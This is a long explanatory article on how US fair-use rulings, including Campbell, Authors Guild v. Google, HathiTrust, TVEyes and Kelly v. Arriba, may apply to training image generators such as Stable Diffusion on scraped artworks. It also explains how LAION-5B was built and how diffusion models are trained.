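# US fair-use rulings as precedent for training image generators on scraped artworks

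## US copyright, fair use and how an image generator is trained

An image generator is an AI model that makes new pictures from a written description or another picture. Well-known examples are Midjourney and Stable Diffusion, a family of models from the London company Stability AI. Training such a model takes an enormous number of pictures, which developers have mostly copied from the web in bulk (scraping) without asking permission. Artists, a photo agency and several film studios have sued over this in the United States. The companies' main defense is fair use, the rule in section 107 of the US Copyright Act that makes some copying without permission lawful. As of early December 2026, no US court appears to have decided whether fair use covers training an image generator, so both sides argue from rulings about other things, such as scanned books, search-engine thumbnails, a Warhol portrait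 and chatbots.

### What copyright protects in a picture

The Copyright Act gives the owner of a work several exclusive rights. The two most relevant here are the reproduction right, which covers making copies, and the derivative-work right, which covers making new works based on the old one, such as a translation or a film version. In *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose Music, Inc.* (1994), the U.S. Supreme Court quoted the statute's definition of a derivative work, which includes art reproductions and "any other form in which a work may be recast, transformed, or adapted."

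Someone who sues for copyright infringement must prove that they own a valid copyright and that the defendant copied original parts of the work. The U.S. Copyright Office, which advises Congress on copyright, notes in its report on AI training, *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025), that even a version with significant changes infringes if it is "substantially similar" to the protected parts of the original.

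Section 102(b) of the Copyright Act excludes ideas, processes, methods and concepts from copyright, and anyone may copy facts. A photographer who takes a picture of a lighthouse at dusk owns the copyright in that picture, including its framing and light, but others may still photograph lighthouses at dusk or use long exposure. Style is also unprotected, because it runs through many pictures and copyright attaches to the expression in each one. Other artists may therefore paint new scenes in a painter's style, though the painter can stop them from copying a canvas.

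The line between style and protected expression can be hard to find in practice. A style appears only in particular pictures, so someone who imitates it closely may also copy a composition or a cartoon character, which copyright can protect separately. In October 2026, several AI companies faced a suit from EVOX Productions over about 104,000 car photographs. They argued, among other things, that the generated pictures copied only a photographic "look", according to *Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt move to dismiss EVOX's car-photo suit* (2026) from PayAuthors, a news site that follows AI copyright cases. In July 2026, a New York federal judge dismissed, at least for now, a freelance artist's claim that the publisher Hachette had used AI to turn his artwork into book covers. The judge found that the artist had not shown substantial similarity between his art and the covers, according to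 Law360's *Hachette Gets AI Book Cover IP Claims Tossed, For Now*.

The argument that copyright does not protect style helps a company only against complaints about the pictures its model produces. To train the model, the developer copied whole pictures, which took their protected expression along with their style, whatever the model later produces. The company needs another defense for those copies, and it can argue fair use.

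### The four factors and the burden of proof

Judges invented fair use long before Congress wrote it down. In *Folsom v. Marsh*, an 1841 case, Justice Joseph Story told courts to look at the purpose of the borrowing, the quantity and value of what the borrower took, and the harm to sales of the original. Congress put the doctrine into the 1976 Copyright Act, intending to restate it and not to change it. The text of section 107, in the U.S. Code's *Limitations on exclusive rights*, opens with examples of purposes that may be fair, including criticism, news reporting, teaching and research. It then sets out four factors that a court must consider:

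1. The purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial. Judges ask under this heading whether a use is "transformative", a term that needs its own explanation below.
2. The nature of the copyrighted work. Fair use is harder to establish for creative works than for factual ones, which tends to favor painters and illustrators.
3. The amount and substantiality of the portion used, compared with the whole work. Image developers copy entire pictures. But the permissible amount varies with the purpose, and in an earlier case about home videotaping the Supreme Court accepted the copying of whole television programs.
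4. The effect of the use on the potential market for the work, or on its value. Courts consider what would happen if everyone did what the defendant did, and they count harm to the market for licensed derivative works as well as to the original.

No single factor decides fair use, and no formula combines them. In *Campbell*, the Supreme Court told judges to weigh the results together, case by case, in light of copyright's purpose of promoting science and the arts.

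Fair use is an affirmative defense, so once the owner has shown copying, the company has to prove that the copying was fair. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, restated this in 2020 in *Dr. Seuss Enterprises v. ComicMix*, which the Copyright Office cites. An owner who brings no evidence of harm still takes a large risk, even though missing evidence should hurt the company. In June 2025 a California judge ruled for Meta in a suit over books it had used to train a language model. *The Open Questions in U.S. Generative AI Copyright Litigation* (Dunning and Bepko, 2026) recounts that he did so after finding that the authors had offered no evidence that the model's output was flooding the market for their books.

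### How "transformative" entered the law

The word "transformative" comes from *Toward a Fair Use Standard*, a 1990 *Harvard Law Review* article by Pierre Leval, then a federal trial judge in New York. It does not appear in section 107. Leval thought the case for fair use depended mainly on whether, and to what extent, the borrower had used the material in a different manner or for a different purpose from the original. Repackaging or republishing the original would not be enough.

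Four years later the Supreme Court adopted the idea in *Campbell*. The rap group 2 Live Crew had released a parody of Roy Orbison's "Oh, Pretty Woman" after the song's publisher, Acuff-Rose, refused permission. The trial court found the parody fair, but the appeals court reversed, presuming that a commercial use was unfair and that it harmed the market. A unanimous Supreme Court rejected both presumptions. It held that judges should ask whether the new work merely replaces the original or "adds something new, with a further purpose or different character." The more transformative the new work, the less its commercial purpose counts against it, and the less safely a judge can infer that buyers will take it in place of the original. The Court added that a refusal of permission does not weigh against the borrower, since fair use requires no permission.

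All of this helps AI companies, which are commercial and mostly did not ask permission. But *Campbell* has limits that help artists too. 2 Live Crew did not win outright, because the group had offered no evidence about the market for a non-parody rap version of the song, and the Court sent the case back. The Court also wanted a justification for borrowing from this particular work. A parody has one, because it must evoke its target to mock it. Someone who borrows a work merely "to avoid the drudgery in working up something fresh" has a much weaker claim.

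An image generator does not comment on the pictures it was trained on, so it lacks the parodist's justification for copying. A developer can answer that it copied the pictures to extract statistical patterns, and that nobody looks at a training file for the sake of the art. The strength of that answer depends on what counts as the "use". The purpose of training alone looks quite different from that of a painting, but the purposes look closer if the use includes the pictures customers generate, some of which may compete with the paintings for the same jobs. The Copyright Office leans toward the wider view. It would examine each act of copying separately but judge it in the context of the overall use, because training is rarely a developer's ultimate goal.

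The statute also gives a copyright owner the exclusive right to works in which the original is "transformed", yet under the same statute a "transformative" use can be fair without the owner's consent. If every change of form counted as transformative, the derivative-work right would protect little. The Supreme Court addressed this problem in *Andy Warhol Foundation for Visual Arts, Inc. v. Goldsmith* (2023), stressing that a difference of purpose or character is a matter of degree.

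### Which rulings bind which courts

A federal copyright suit begins in a district court, where a single judge presides. The loser can appeal to the circuit court for that region and then ask the Supreme Court to take the case, which it rarely does. *Campbell* went through all three levels. A Supreme Court ruling binds every court in the country on federal law. A circuit court's ruling binds the district courts in its region, and judges elsewhere may follow it but don't have to. A district court's ruling binds no other court.

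A district court ruling does not bind other judges, even in the same district. In June 2025 two judges of the Northern District of California ruled within days of each other on language models trained on books. Judge William Alsup, in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, held that competition from output that does not itself infringe is not a harm copyright recognizes. Judge Vincent Chhabria, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, thought a flood of such output could count as harm if the plaintiffs proved it. Dunning and Bepko describe both rulings.

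The main image-generator suits are all in California, which is in the Ninth Circuit. *Andersen v. Stability AI*, a class action by artists against Stability AI, Midjourney, DeviantArt and Runway, is before Judge William Orrick in the Northern District. He has set the hearing on summary judgment (a decision without trial) for September 29, 2027, according to PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026). Judge Trina Thompson, in the same district, is hearing the photo agency Getty Images' suit against Stability AI, according to Bloomberg Law's *Getty's AI Copyright Suit Survives Stability's Bid for Dismissal* (2026). Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. are suing Midjourney in a California federal court, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*.

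Getty first sued Stability AI in Delaware, which is in the Third Circuit. Stability AI asked to move the case to California, and on August 14, 2025, before the judge had ruled on that request, Getty dropped the Delaware suit and filed a new complaint in the Northern District of California. In September 2026 the Third Circuit decided *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, the first appellate ruling on copying to train AI. That decision would have bound a Delaware judge, but it is only persuasive authority in California.

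| Ruling | Court | Weight in the California image suits |
|---|---|---|
| *Campbell* (1994), *Google v. Oracle* (2021), *Warhol* (2023) | Supreme Court | Binding |
| *Sega v. Accolade* (1992), *Sony v. Connectix* (2000), *Kelly v. Arriba Soft* (2003), *Perfect 10 v. Amazon* (2007) | Ninth Circuit | Binding |
| *Authors Guild v. Google* (2015) | Second Circuit | Persuasive |
| *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* (2026) | Third Circuit | Persuasive |
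| *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta* (2025) | Northern District of California | Persuasive |

A binding ruling settles a rule of law, but a later judge can still find that the facts differ enough for the rule to produce a different result. None of the cases in the table was about an image generator, so most of the argument in the pending suits will be over how similar their facts are to those cases. The Copyright Office's report is not binding.

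### From web page to generated picture

Whether the facts are similar depends on what developers do with the pictures. Stable Diffusion is the best example because researchers have published its basic design and the main source of its training pictures.

That source is LAION-5B, a list of 5.85 billion image links with captions from the German non-profit LAION. Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022, *LAION-5B*) started from Common Crawl, a public archive that takes a snapshot of around three billion web pages about once a month. They searched the code of those pages for images with "alt-text", a short description for blind users and search engines. Each image address and its alt-text made a candidate pair.

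At this stage LAION had only addresses and text, so it had to download each picture to check whether the caption matched. It used about 300 small cloud computers, each of which processed 10,000 links in 10 to 15 minutes. LAION then ran CLIP, an OpenAI model that scores how well a text matches an image, and removed the pairs with low scores. This cut about 50 billion candidates to just under six billion. The downloads were the first copies in the chain. LAION says it discarded the pictures afterward, but in the Copyright Office's view a developer has made copies even if it later deletes them.

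Each entry in the files LAION released has a link to a picture, a caption, the picture's dimensions and a few automatic scores, including one for the likely presence of a watermark, but not the picture itself. Such a list can reproduce text but not photographs. In its complaint against Stability AI, Getty Images (2025) calls its captions original creative works in their own right and accuses the company of copying them along with more than 12 million photographs. Schuhmann and colleagues recommended using LAION-5B in its original state only for academic research, but the creators of Stable Diffusion trained on parts of it, including the English-language pairs and a selection of images that a model had rated as attractive. *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025) reports that a later cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, has about 5.5 billion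 pairs, and mentions an estimate of 700 million duplicate images in the original list.

A developer who wants to train on the list has to download the pictures again from the original websites, then resizes them to suit the model and moves them to fast storage. The Copyright Office considers that downloading works, transferring them between storage systems, converting them to another format and making modified versions all involve the reproduction right. This is the clearest copying in the whole process, and most commenters to the Office agreed or did not dispute that gathering training data involves copying.

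The next step is to encode each picture, because working directly on millions of pixels is slow and expensive. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021), the paper behind Stable Diffusion, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues do this with a separate network called an autoencoder. Its encoder turns a picture *x* into a much smaller grid of numbers *z*, and its decoder turns *z* back into a picture that looks almost the same as *x*. If the encoder shrinks each side by a factor of eight, a picture of 512 by 512 pixels becomes a grid of 64 by 64. A person could not recognize the picture from the grid, but that probably makes no legal difference, because a JPEG file is still a copy even though it also stores a picture as numbers that nobody can read by eye.

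Then the training proper begins. The training program takes an encoded picture and mixes in random noise, a little or a lot depending on a randomly chosen step number *t*. The model receives the noisy grid *z<sub>t</sub>*, the step number and a numerical form of the caption, and from these it must estimate the noise. Its score is the squared difference between its estimate and the noise that the program really added:

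$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \tau_\theta(y)) \rVert^2\right]$$

Here ε is the true noise, ε<sub>θ</sub> is the model's estimate, *y* is the caption and τ<sub>θ</sub> is the network that turns the caption into numbers. The symbol 𝔼 means the average over many pictures, captions and amounts of noise. After each batch of pictures, the program adjusts the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its estimates, to make *L* slightly lower. Over very many repetitions, the weights come to reflect which shapes and colors tend to go with which words. Good captions matter for this, and Getty says its detailed captions are one reason AI developers want its pictures.

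Each batch also passes through the computer's working memory, and federal appeals courts have reached different results on whether data held there counts as a copy. The Ninth Circuit held in *MAI Systems v. Peak Computer* (1993) that software loaded into memory was a copy when it stayed there long enough for a technician to use it. The Second Circuit found no copy in *Cartoon Network v. CSC Holdings* (2008), where a system held pieces of a television stream for no more than 1.2 seconds. The Copyright Office thinks the answer for AI training depends on the hardware and software, and adds that these brief copies may matter little compared with all the others. Whether the finished weights contain copies of some training pictures is a bigger and disputed question.

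To generate a picture, the model starts from a grid of pure noise and a user's description. The model estimates the noise and the program removes some of it, repeating these steps, often dozens of times, until the grid is clean. The decoder then turns the grid into a picture. The program doesn't open any training files during this process, but users have obtained near-exact film stills and recognizable characters from image generators. The Copyright Office considers such output likely to infringe the reproduction right.

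## Authors Guild v. Google: why scanning whole books was fair use, and what carries over to artworks

Training an image generator means copying huge numbers of whole creative works. In 2015 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont, ruled on copying at that scale when it held that Google could scan copyrighted books without permission to build a search engine for them. AI companies rely on that ruling, and copyright owners think they misread it. The Copyright Alliance, which represents owners, argued in an October 2026 brief in the New York copyright litigation against OpenAI that the book-scanning case is distinguishable. It added that earlier fair use rulings do not dictate the result even when the technologies are similar. Judges in the California image suits don't have to follow the Second Circuit's ruling, but they will probably have to address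 it.

### What Google copied and what it showed

The Second Circuit's *Authors Guild v. Google, Inc.* (2015) describes how Google began making agreements in 2004 with large research libraries, including those of Michigan, Harvard, Stanford and Oxford. The libraries chose books from their collections, and Google scanned every page, extracted the text in machine-readable form and indexed it. Google also kept the page images, partly to improve the text as conversion software got better. By the time of the ruling it had processed more than 20 million books, some in copyright and some not. Most were non-fiction and out of print.

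Anyone could search the full text of this collection for free. A search listed the books that contained a word and how many times it appeared in each. Google sometimes added links for buying a book, and it identified libraries that held it. It showed no advertising on the search function and took no payment when a user bought a book through a link. A research tool called ngrams used the whole collection to chart how often a word or phrase appeared in print over the centuries. A historian could use it to see when writers stopped treating "the United States" as a plural.

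Google also displayed "snippets" of the books, and the court later paid close attention to how little text they showed. A snippet was normally an eighth of a page, or about three lines. A search for a term showed at most three snippets from a book and no more than one from any page. Repeating the search showed the same snippets, even on another computer. Google permanently blocked one snippet on every page and one whole page in every ten, which together made up about 22% of a book's text. It switched snippets off for dictionaries, cookbooks and books of short poems, where a few lines might be all a reader wanted. It also removed any book from snippet view if the rights holder asked.

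The plaintiffs' lawyers tested these limits by having researchers search their clients' books for weeks. The researchers never recovered as much as 16% of a book, and the pieces they recovered were mostly scattered.

The suit began in 2005. The parties negotiated a settlement that would have required Google to pay rights holders and allowed it to make much wider use of the scans, but the trial judge rejected it in 2011 as unfair to the authors who had not taken part. In 2013 he ruled for Google on summary judgment. Three authors, Jim Bouton, Betty Miles and Joseph Goulden, appealed, and the Second Circuit affirmed.

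### HathiTrust, a search tool that displayed no text

The same appeals court had decided an easier case about some of the same scans 16 months earlier. Google had given the libraries digital copies of their own books, and a group of universities pooled these in a repository called HathiTrust, which held more than ten million works. The public could search the repository, but unless the copyright owner had agreed to more, the results gave only page numbers and the number of times a term appeared on each page, without any of the text.

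In *Authors Guild, Inc. v. HathiTrust* (2014), the Second Circuit called a searchable database "quintessentially transformative". It saw little or no resemblance between a page of a book and the list of page numbers a search returns, and it noted that authors do not write in order to make text searches possible. But it corrected the trial judge for relying on the library's "invaluable" contribution to science and the arts. In its view, usefulness does not make a copy transformative; the copy has to serve a new and different function and must not substitute for the original. The same objection would apply to an AI company that argues from the general benefits of its model.

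The judges accepted the libraries' copying of every page of every book, because a search tool needs the full text. They also accepted that the libraries kept four copies of each work, on two servers and two backup tapes, as reasonable protection against overload and data loss.

The authors argued that each copy in the search system harmed their market because it was a lost chance to sell a license for searching. The Second Circuit answered that lost license fees count as market harm only when the use substitutes for the original. It gave the example of a bad review that quotes a book and reduces its sales. The book's author has no claim, because nobody reads the review in place of the book. Artists who say that developers should have paid them for training will have to address this reasoning.

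Judges still cite *HathiTrust* for that point. The Tenth Circuit did so in a 2026 decision, *Whyte Monkee Productions v. Netflix*, which the case database Go Syfert quotes on its page for *Authors Guild, Inc. v. HathiTrust*. The court said the library search tool was not a market substitute for the books because it was highly transformative and generally did not reproduce the text for the searcher.

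### Judge Leval's reasoning, factor by factor

Pierre Leval, whose 1990 article had introduced the word "transformative", wrote the *Google* opinion as an appeals judge. In it, he warned against taking the word too literally. A film transforms the novel it is based on, in the ordinary sense of the word, but the filmmaker still needs the novelist's permission. Leval distinguished changes of form, which usually produce derivative works, from copying in order to criticize a work or provide information about it. He also repeated *Campbell*'s requirement that copying be justified. In his reading, a writer may not take another author's expression wholesale merely because it would convey the new message well.

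**Purpose and character.** Google justified its scanning on the ground that it gave people information about books they could not otherwise get. A searcher could learn which of millions of books used a term. Leval counted the ngrams tool as part of this purpose, and he thought snippets added to it because a bare word count can mislead. Someone looking for books on Einstein's theories might find one that mentions "Einstein" 39 times, and a snippet could reveal that Einstein is the author's cat. Google is a commercial company and hoped to strengthen its position in web search, but Leval saw no reason to let that outweigh a convincing transformative purpose when the service did not significantly compete with the books.

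**Nature of the work.** The plaintiffs' books were all factual, but Leval did not count this in Google's favor and said he would have reached the same view about fiction.

**Amount copied.** Google copied entire books, and Leval held that it had to, because a searcher could not rely on an index of half a book to find out whether the book contains a word. He then asked how much text Google made available to the public as a possible substitute, rather than how much it copied, which made the snippet limits important. Leval pointed out that even all the words of a book would be a poor substitute if they appeared in alphabetical order, and he thought the scattered fragments the researchers had collected were not "substantial" in the statute's sense.

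**Effect on the market.** Leval accepted that authors would lose some sales because of snippets, but he required a meaningful or significant effect. He also thought many of the lost sales would concern things copyright does not protect. His example was a student who needs to know when Franklin Roosevelt caught polio. A snippet from a biography gives the year, 1921, and the student no longer needs the book. The biographer loses that reader only because the student wanted a fact, which the biographer does not own.

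The plaintiffs also argued that search and snippets were themselves derivative works, so the market for them belonged to authors. They pointed to schemes such as Amazon's Search Inside the Book, in which publishers let readers view parts of a text. The Second Circuit replied that those schemes let people read substantial portions of a book, so publishers were licensing something different from what Google provided. An author has no exclusive right to supply information about a work. Leval contrasted snippets with telephone ringtones, which are just as short. A ringtone seller picks the best-loved passage of a song, and the buyer wants to hear it, so a ringtone is a small performance. The position of the search term determines which lines a snippet contains, and those lines help the searcher judge whether the book is relevant.

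Leval took more seriously the objection that hackers could steal the scans and put them online, which could cause the books to lose their value. He agreed that a copier who unreasonably exposed authors to that risk might lose the defense, but the objection failed on the evidence. Google had kept the scans on computers cut off from public internet access, behind the same security it used for its own secrets, and the authors' own security expert had praised the system.

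### The limits of the ruling

Leval began the *Google* opinion by saying that the dispute "tests the boundaries of fair use", and he qualified the result in several places. He approved snippets as Google designed them at the time. A tool that revealed a coherent block amounting to 16% of a book would have raised a "very different question". He wrote that the authors' claim would have been strong if Google had put the digitized books online for people to read.

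The Second Circuit took up that possibility twice in the next nine years. *Fox News Network, LLC v. TVEyes, Inc.* (2018) concerned a company that recorded more than 1,400 television and radio channels around the clock, made the transcripts searchable and charged businesses and other professional clients about $500 a month. A client could enter a product name, find the broadcasts that mentioned it and watch clips of up to ten minutes. Fox News did not challenge the search function on appeal, and the judges said they were neither upholding nor rejecting it, but considered only the function that let clients watch clips.

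The court found the watch function "somewhat transformative" because it saved clients from monitoring weeks of television. But the clips were unaltered, and clients watched them to learn the news, as ordinary viewers do. News items are short, so ten minutes of video usually gave a client everything Fox had broadcast on the subject. Judge Lewis Kaplan agreed with the result but doubted that the watch function was transformative at all. He compared the search function to finding fish, and the watch function to laying them on ice for the customer, unchanged.

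The judges also counted lost license fees against TVEyes. The company's success showed that customers would pay well for such a service, so TVEyes or a similar company should have been willing to pay Fox for its programs. This reasoning is in slight tension with *HathiTrust*. The Second Circuit addressed the tension by saying that owners can demand a license only for a use that would otherwise infringe, and that only traditional, reasonable or likely markets count. The first limit is partly circular, since a use infringes only if it is not fair, which is what the court is trying to decide. The judges could avoid this problem in *TVEyes* because clients received Fox's actual programs, but a court considering AI training will find it harder to avoid.

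The other case involved the Internet Archive, a non-profit that scanned printed books and lent the scans online for free. Its website had more than 3.2 million digital copies of copyrighted books. Except for a few months in 2020, it lent no more copies of a title at one time than it or its partner libraries held on paper. Four publishers sued over 127 books, and the Second Circuit ruled for them in *Hachette Book Group, Inc. v. Internet Archive* (2024), even though it considered the lending non-commercial. The scans served the same purpose as the printed books, which was to let people read them. The Archive argued that it used technology to deliver books more efficiently, as the home video recorder had done for television, but the judges answered that the publishers' own e-books already offered that efficiency.

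By then the Supreme Court had decided *Warhol*, and the Second Circuit relied on the warning in that decision that too broad an idea of transformative use would override the copyright owner's right to make derivative works. The Second Circuit also required the Archive to disprove market harm. The Archive's expert had found that library e-book loans of the disputed titles fell after the Archive ended its looser pandemic lending. If the Archive's copies had been substituting for those loans, the loans should have risen. The court still held that the Archive had not disproved harm.

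*Hachette* left the earlier rulings on scanning in place. The judges distinguished them because Google and HathiTrust had copied whole books to build a search tool and had not shown the full copies to anyone. TVEyes and the Internet Archive gave the public the works themselves. An image generator normally neither provides a search tool nor gives the public the copied works, so both sides can draw on these cases.

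### The argument from non-expressive use

The most developed theory for extending the book rulings to AI comes from Matthew Sag, a law professor at Emory University. Sag set out its core in a 2009 article, *Copyright and Copy-Reliant Technology*, and was one of two lawyers whom the Second Circuit listed in *HathiTrust* as counsel for a group of digital humanities and law scholars that filed a brief in the case. His term is "non-expressive use", meaning copying that draws facts or patterns from a work without conveying its expression to anyone. Applied to image generators, the argument runs as follows:

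1. Copyright protects original expression, not facts, ideas or general patterns.
2. The exclusive rights exist so that authors can control how their expression reaches the public. An author loses customers to a copy when people get the expression from the copy instead.
3. Some technologies must copy whole works but deliver none of the expression to anyone. A plagiarism checker stores student essays and compares new ones with them, and no one reads the stored essays for their own sake.
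4. Copying of this kind does not interfere with what copyright reserves to the author, so it should normally be fair, even when a company copies whole works for profit.
5. Training is copying of this kind. The program measures how shapes and colors relate to captions, and what remains in the weights is the result of those measurements.
6. Generated pictures need separate treatment. If one of them reproduces protected expression, the owner can sue over that picture. The others copy no one.

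If all of this holds, training an image generator is normally fair use.

The rulings support the first half of the argument fairly well. The Fourth Circuit held in 2009 that a plagiarism checker's copying was fair use, and the judges in both *HathiTrust* and *Google* cited that decision with approval. In *HathiTrust* the judges stressed that the search tool put no new human-readable copies into circulation. The claim about what the exclusive rights are for is less secure. Congress made reproduction a separate right from distribution and public display, so an owner can sue over a copy that is never distributed or shown to the public. The judges excused such copying as fair use on the facts, after looking at what the copies were for, and none held that it falls outside copyright. Sag's principle is a reasonable generalization from their decisions, but it goes beyond what they decided.

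Most of the disagreement is over the claim that training is non-expressive. In its 2025 report, the Copyright Office called this claim mistaken. It observed that developers train image models on selected attractive pictures because those pictures lead to attractive output, and concluded that training a model to generate expressive content is not a non-expressive use. Stable Diffusion's creators selected some of their training images for attractiveness, so they evidently wanted the model to learn from how the pictures looked, and not just from facts about what they showed.

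That point is strong but not decisive, because much of what makes a picture attractive, such as soft side lighting, is technique that copyright doesn't protect. A developer can admit that training draws on how artists express things and still deny that the model takes any artist's protected expression. To defeat the developer's argument, an artist would have to show that protected expression remains in the weights or the output, or persuade the court that copying expressive works to make more expressive works is itself the wrong kind of purpose for fair use. The Office relies on the second of these arguments, which the Second Circuit did not have to consider in its book cases.

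Treating generated pictures separately from training also raises problems. In a 2023 article, *Copyright Safety for Generative AI*, Sag accepted that the argument weakens if models reproduce their training examples, and he identified cartoon characters as a particular risk for image generators. Courts may also refuse to separate training from output so sharply. Although Leval analyzed search and snippets separately, as developers would like a court to do with training and output, he judged the scanning by its purpose and by what the public eventually received from it. A judge who applied his method to an image generator would also consider the pictures it produces.

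### Testing the comparison with an image generator

The facts that mattered in *Google* compare with those of a typical image generator like this:

| | Google Books | Image generator |
|---|---|---|
| Amount copied | Whole books | Whole pictures |
| What users get | Information about books, with scattered snippets | New pictures |
| Original expression shown | Less than 16% of a book after weeks of searching | Usually none that anyone can recognize, occasionally a near copy |
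| Route to the original | Title, libraries, sometimes a link to buy | None |
| Use in place of the original | Rarely possible | Possible for many commercial jobs |
| Charge to users | None | Often a subscription |

The court's acceptance of whole copies carries over most easily to artworks. An artist cannot win simply by showing that a developer downloaded entire pictures, because the Second Circuit has twice approved complete copying of millions of works where the purpose required it. A model trained only on corners of paintings would produce poor pictures, just as an index of half a book would produce poor searches. The creative nature of the pictures is not decisive either, given what Leval wrote about fiction. A profit motive does not rule out fair use, although TVEyes shows that it weighs more heavily when the new purpose is only modestly different. The developer must still prove that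 its purpose is transformative.

Google and the developer of an image generator differ in how much they need each work they copy whole. Google needed Bouton's book to answer questions about that book. A developer needs a great many pictures but hardly ever a particular one, and leaving out a single photograph would make no noticeable difference to the model. The developer can argue that this shows how little it takes from each photographer. The photographer can reply that a company that could have used other pictures, including licensed ones or ones out of copyright, has a weak justification for taking this one without asking. Leval's insistence on a justification seems to favor the photographer here, but a developer may be unable to find enough substitutes for billions of pictures, and neither *Google* nor *HathiTrust* depended on whether the copier could have used other works.

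#### Information about works, or more works

Each of Google's search results gives the user information about a particular book, but a generated picture of a harbor gives no information about any harbor painting in the training set. This is the largest weakness in the analogy, because Google's whole justification for copying was that it provided such information.

Developers have a partial answer in the ngrams tool, the part of Google Books most like training. The tool draws statistics from the whole collection without directing the user to any one book, and the Second Circuit counted it in Google's favor. On this reading, Leval approved extracting statistical patterns from a large collection of copyrighted works, and developers do the same with pictures when they train a model.

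Unlike ngrams, which charts word frequencies, an image generator uses the statistics it extracts to make pictures. Leval discussed ngrams only briefly and did not need to consider whether Google could have used the same statistics to write and sell new books. His opinion therefore supports the view that extracting patterns is a legitimate purpose, but it gives much less support to the view that fair use covers everything a company later makes from those patterns.

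A less important difference is that image generators don't lead users to the original works. Someone who finds a promising snippet in Google Books knows the book's title and often where to get it, so a search may lead to a sale. Search engines' thumbnails similarly link to full-size pictures. A user of an image generator gets no list of the artists whose work contributed, and the developer usually could not compile one. Leval did not make such links a condition of fair use, but without them a developer has one less reason to think that its copying does artists little harm.

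#### How much of the original reaches the public

The developers' reply is strongest on how much of the originals the public sees. Every Google snippet contained an author's actual words, and the court still held that Google's use was fair. If an ordinary generated picture contains nobody's protected expression, an image generator shows the public less of the originals than Google did.

Google's exception for short poems makes the ruling harder to apply to artworks. Google turned off snippets for these poems because a few lines could satisfy a reader. A picture is more like a short poem than a history book, since people take it in all at once, and a near copy from an image generator delivers the entire work. Google could also show that its display limits were fixed and that weeks of hostile testing had failed to get around them. A developer has the burden of proof and would need comparable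 evidence about how often its model reproduces training images. Researchers have measured this with varying results. Filters that block certain requests or outputs could serve a similar purpose to Google's blocked pages, if they work reliably.

Leval's remarks on hacking may matter for models whose weights are public, such as Stable Diffusion. If people can extract training pictures from the weights, releasing the weights looks something like leaving Google's book scans on an open server. The remarks don't apply if the weights contain no retrievable pictures.

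#### License fees and lost work

Developers can use the book cases against one kind of claim for lost fees. Under *HathiTrust*, artists cannot show harm just by saying they would have liked to sell training licenses, and under *Google*, evidence of deals has to concern the same kind of use. The Copyright Alliance argues that strong licensing markets for AI training exist, and its brief cites a series of agreements, including one that lets the AI search company Perplexity display Getty Images' pictures. Leval would probably have treated that agreement as he treated Amazon's book previews, as a license for showing the work, with little bearing on a use that does not show it. Licenses for training itself are better evidence, and artists can cite *TVEyes* to argue that a company's willingness to pay reveals a real market. But TVEyes was delivering Fox's programs to its clients, so the case fully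 supports artists only if a court thinks the model delivers their pictures.

Illustrators' lost work is harder to fit into either side's argument. A book publisher that needs a cover may use an image generator instead of licensing an existing illustration. A developer can compare the publisher to the student in the court's example who wanted the date of Roosevelt's illness, and argue that if the publisher wanted only a style or a subject, which copyright does not protect, the illustrator's loss does not count against fair use.

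The comparison is imperfect because the student wanted a fact rather than the biographer's prose, while the publisher wants a finished picture, which is what the illustrator sells, even if the picture it gets is new. Leval asked whether "the copy" brings a competing substitute to the market. Read strictly, a generated picture that copies nothing would not count. But he was writing about a search engine that could not produce a book, and he did not decide how to treat a product that depends on copying a whole field of work and then competes in it. Judges in California have since disagreed on that question.

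## Image search and software cases on copying as an intermediate step

A judge in the California image suits must follow the Ninth Circuit's decisions on machines that copy whole works, but not the Google Books ruling. Some of those decisions concern websites that copied photographs, so their facts are closer to the pending suits than those of Google Books. Others concern software companies that copied a rival's program to find out how it worked. These software cases are the main source of the law on intermediate copying, which is copying a work as a step towards a product that does not itself show the work. The Supreme Court issued its own software ruling in 2021.

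### Thumbnails made from whole photographs

Leslie Kelly photographed the American West and used his pictures to draw visitors to a website where he sold advertising space, books and travel packages. In January 1999 a search engine called Arriba copied 35 of the pictures. According to the Ninth Circuit's opinion in *Kelly v. Arriba Soft Corporation* (2003), Arriba's crawler, a program that visits web pages automatically, downloaded each picture at full size. The program then made a small, low-resolution thumbnail and deleted the full-size file. People who searched Arriba saw a page of thumbnails and could click through to the site a picture came from.

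The court held that making and showing the thumbnails was fair use. Kelly objected that Arriba had added nothing to his pictures, but the judges thought the copies had a different function from the originals. Kelly wanted viewers to have an aesthetic experience, whereas Arriba wanted to help people find things on the web. The judges accepted that merely moving a work to a new medium is rarely transformative, since a song converted from CD to MP3, for example, is still entertainment. An enlarged thumbnail was too blurry to publish or display, so anyone who wanted a good copy still had to go to Kelly's site, and the search engine led them there.

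Kelly's photographs were creative, but he had already published them online, so the second fair-use factor favored him only slightly. Artists whose pictures a developer scraped from public websites should expect the same result on this factor.

In the next case, Perfect 10, which sold subscriptions to photographs of nude models, sued Google. Other websites had reposted the pictures without permission, and Google's image search indexed those pages and showed thumbnails of the pictures. Perfect 10 had also licensed a company to sell small versions for cell phones, so a free thumbnail could replace something customers paid for. The trial judge ruled against Google, partly for that reason and partly because Google earned advertising money from some of the sites that had reposted the pictures.

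In *Perfect 10, Inc. v. Amazon.com, Inc.* (2007), the Ninth Circuit disagreed with the trial judge about whether Google's thumbnails were fair use. It reasoned that a search engine turns an image into "a pointer directing a user to a source of information", and that this purpose and its public benefit outweighed Google's commercial gain. The trial judge had not found that anyone had downloaded a thumbnail to a phone, so the Ninth Circuit called the market harm hypothetical and counted the fourth factor for neither side, even though Google had the burden of proof.

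The Ninth Circuit weighed public benefit directly against Google's profits, which helps AI companies. The Second Circuit, in *HathiTrust*, refused to treat a copy as transformative just because it was useful. A developer who argues from the general value of its model therefore has somewhat better authority in California than in New York.

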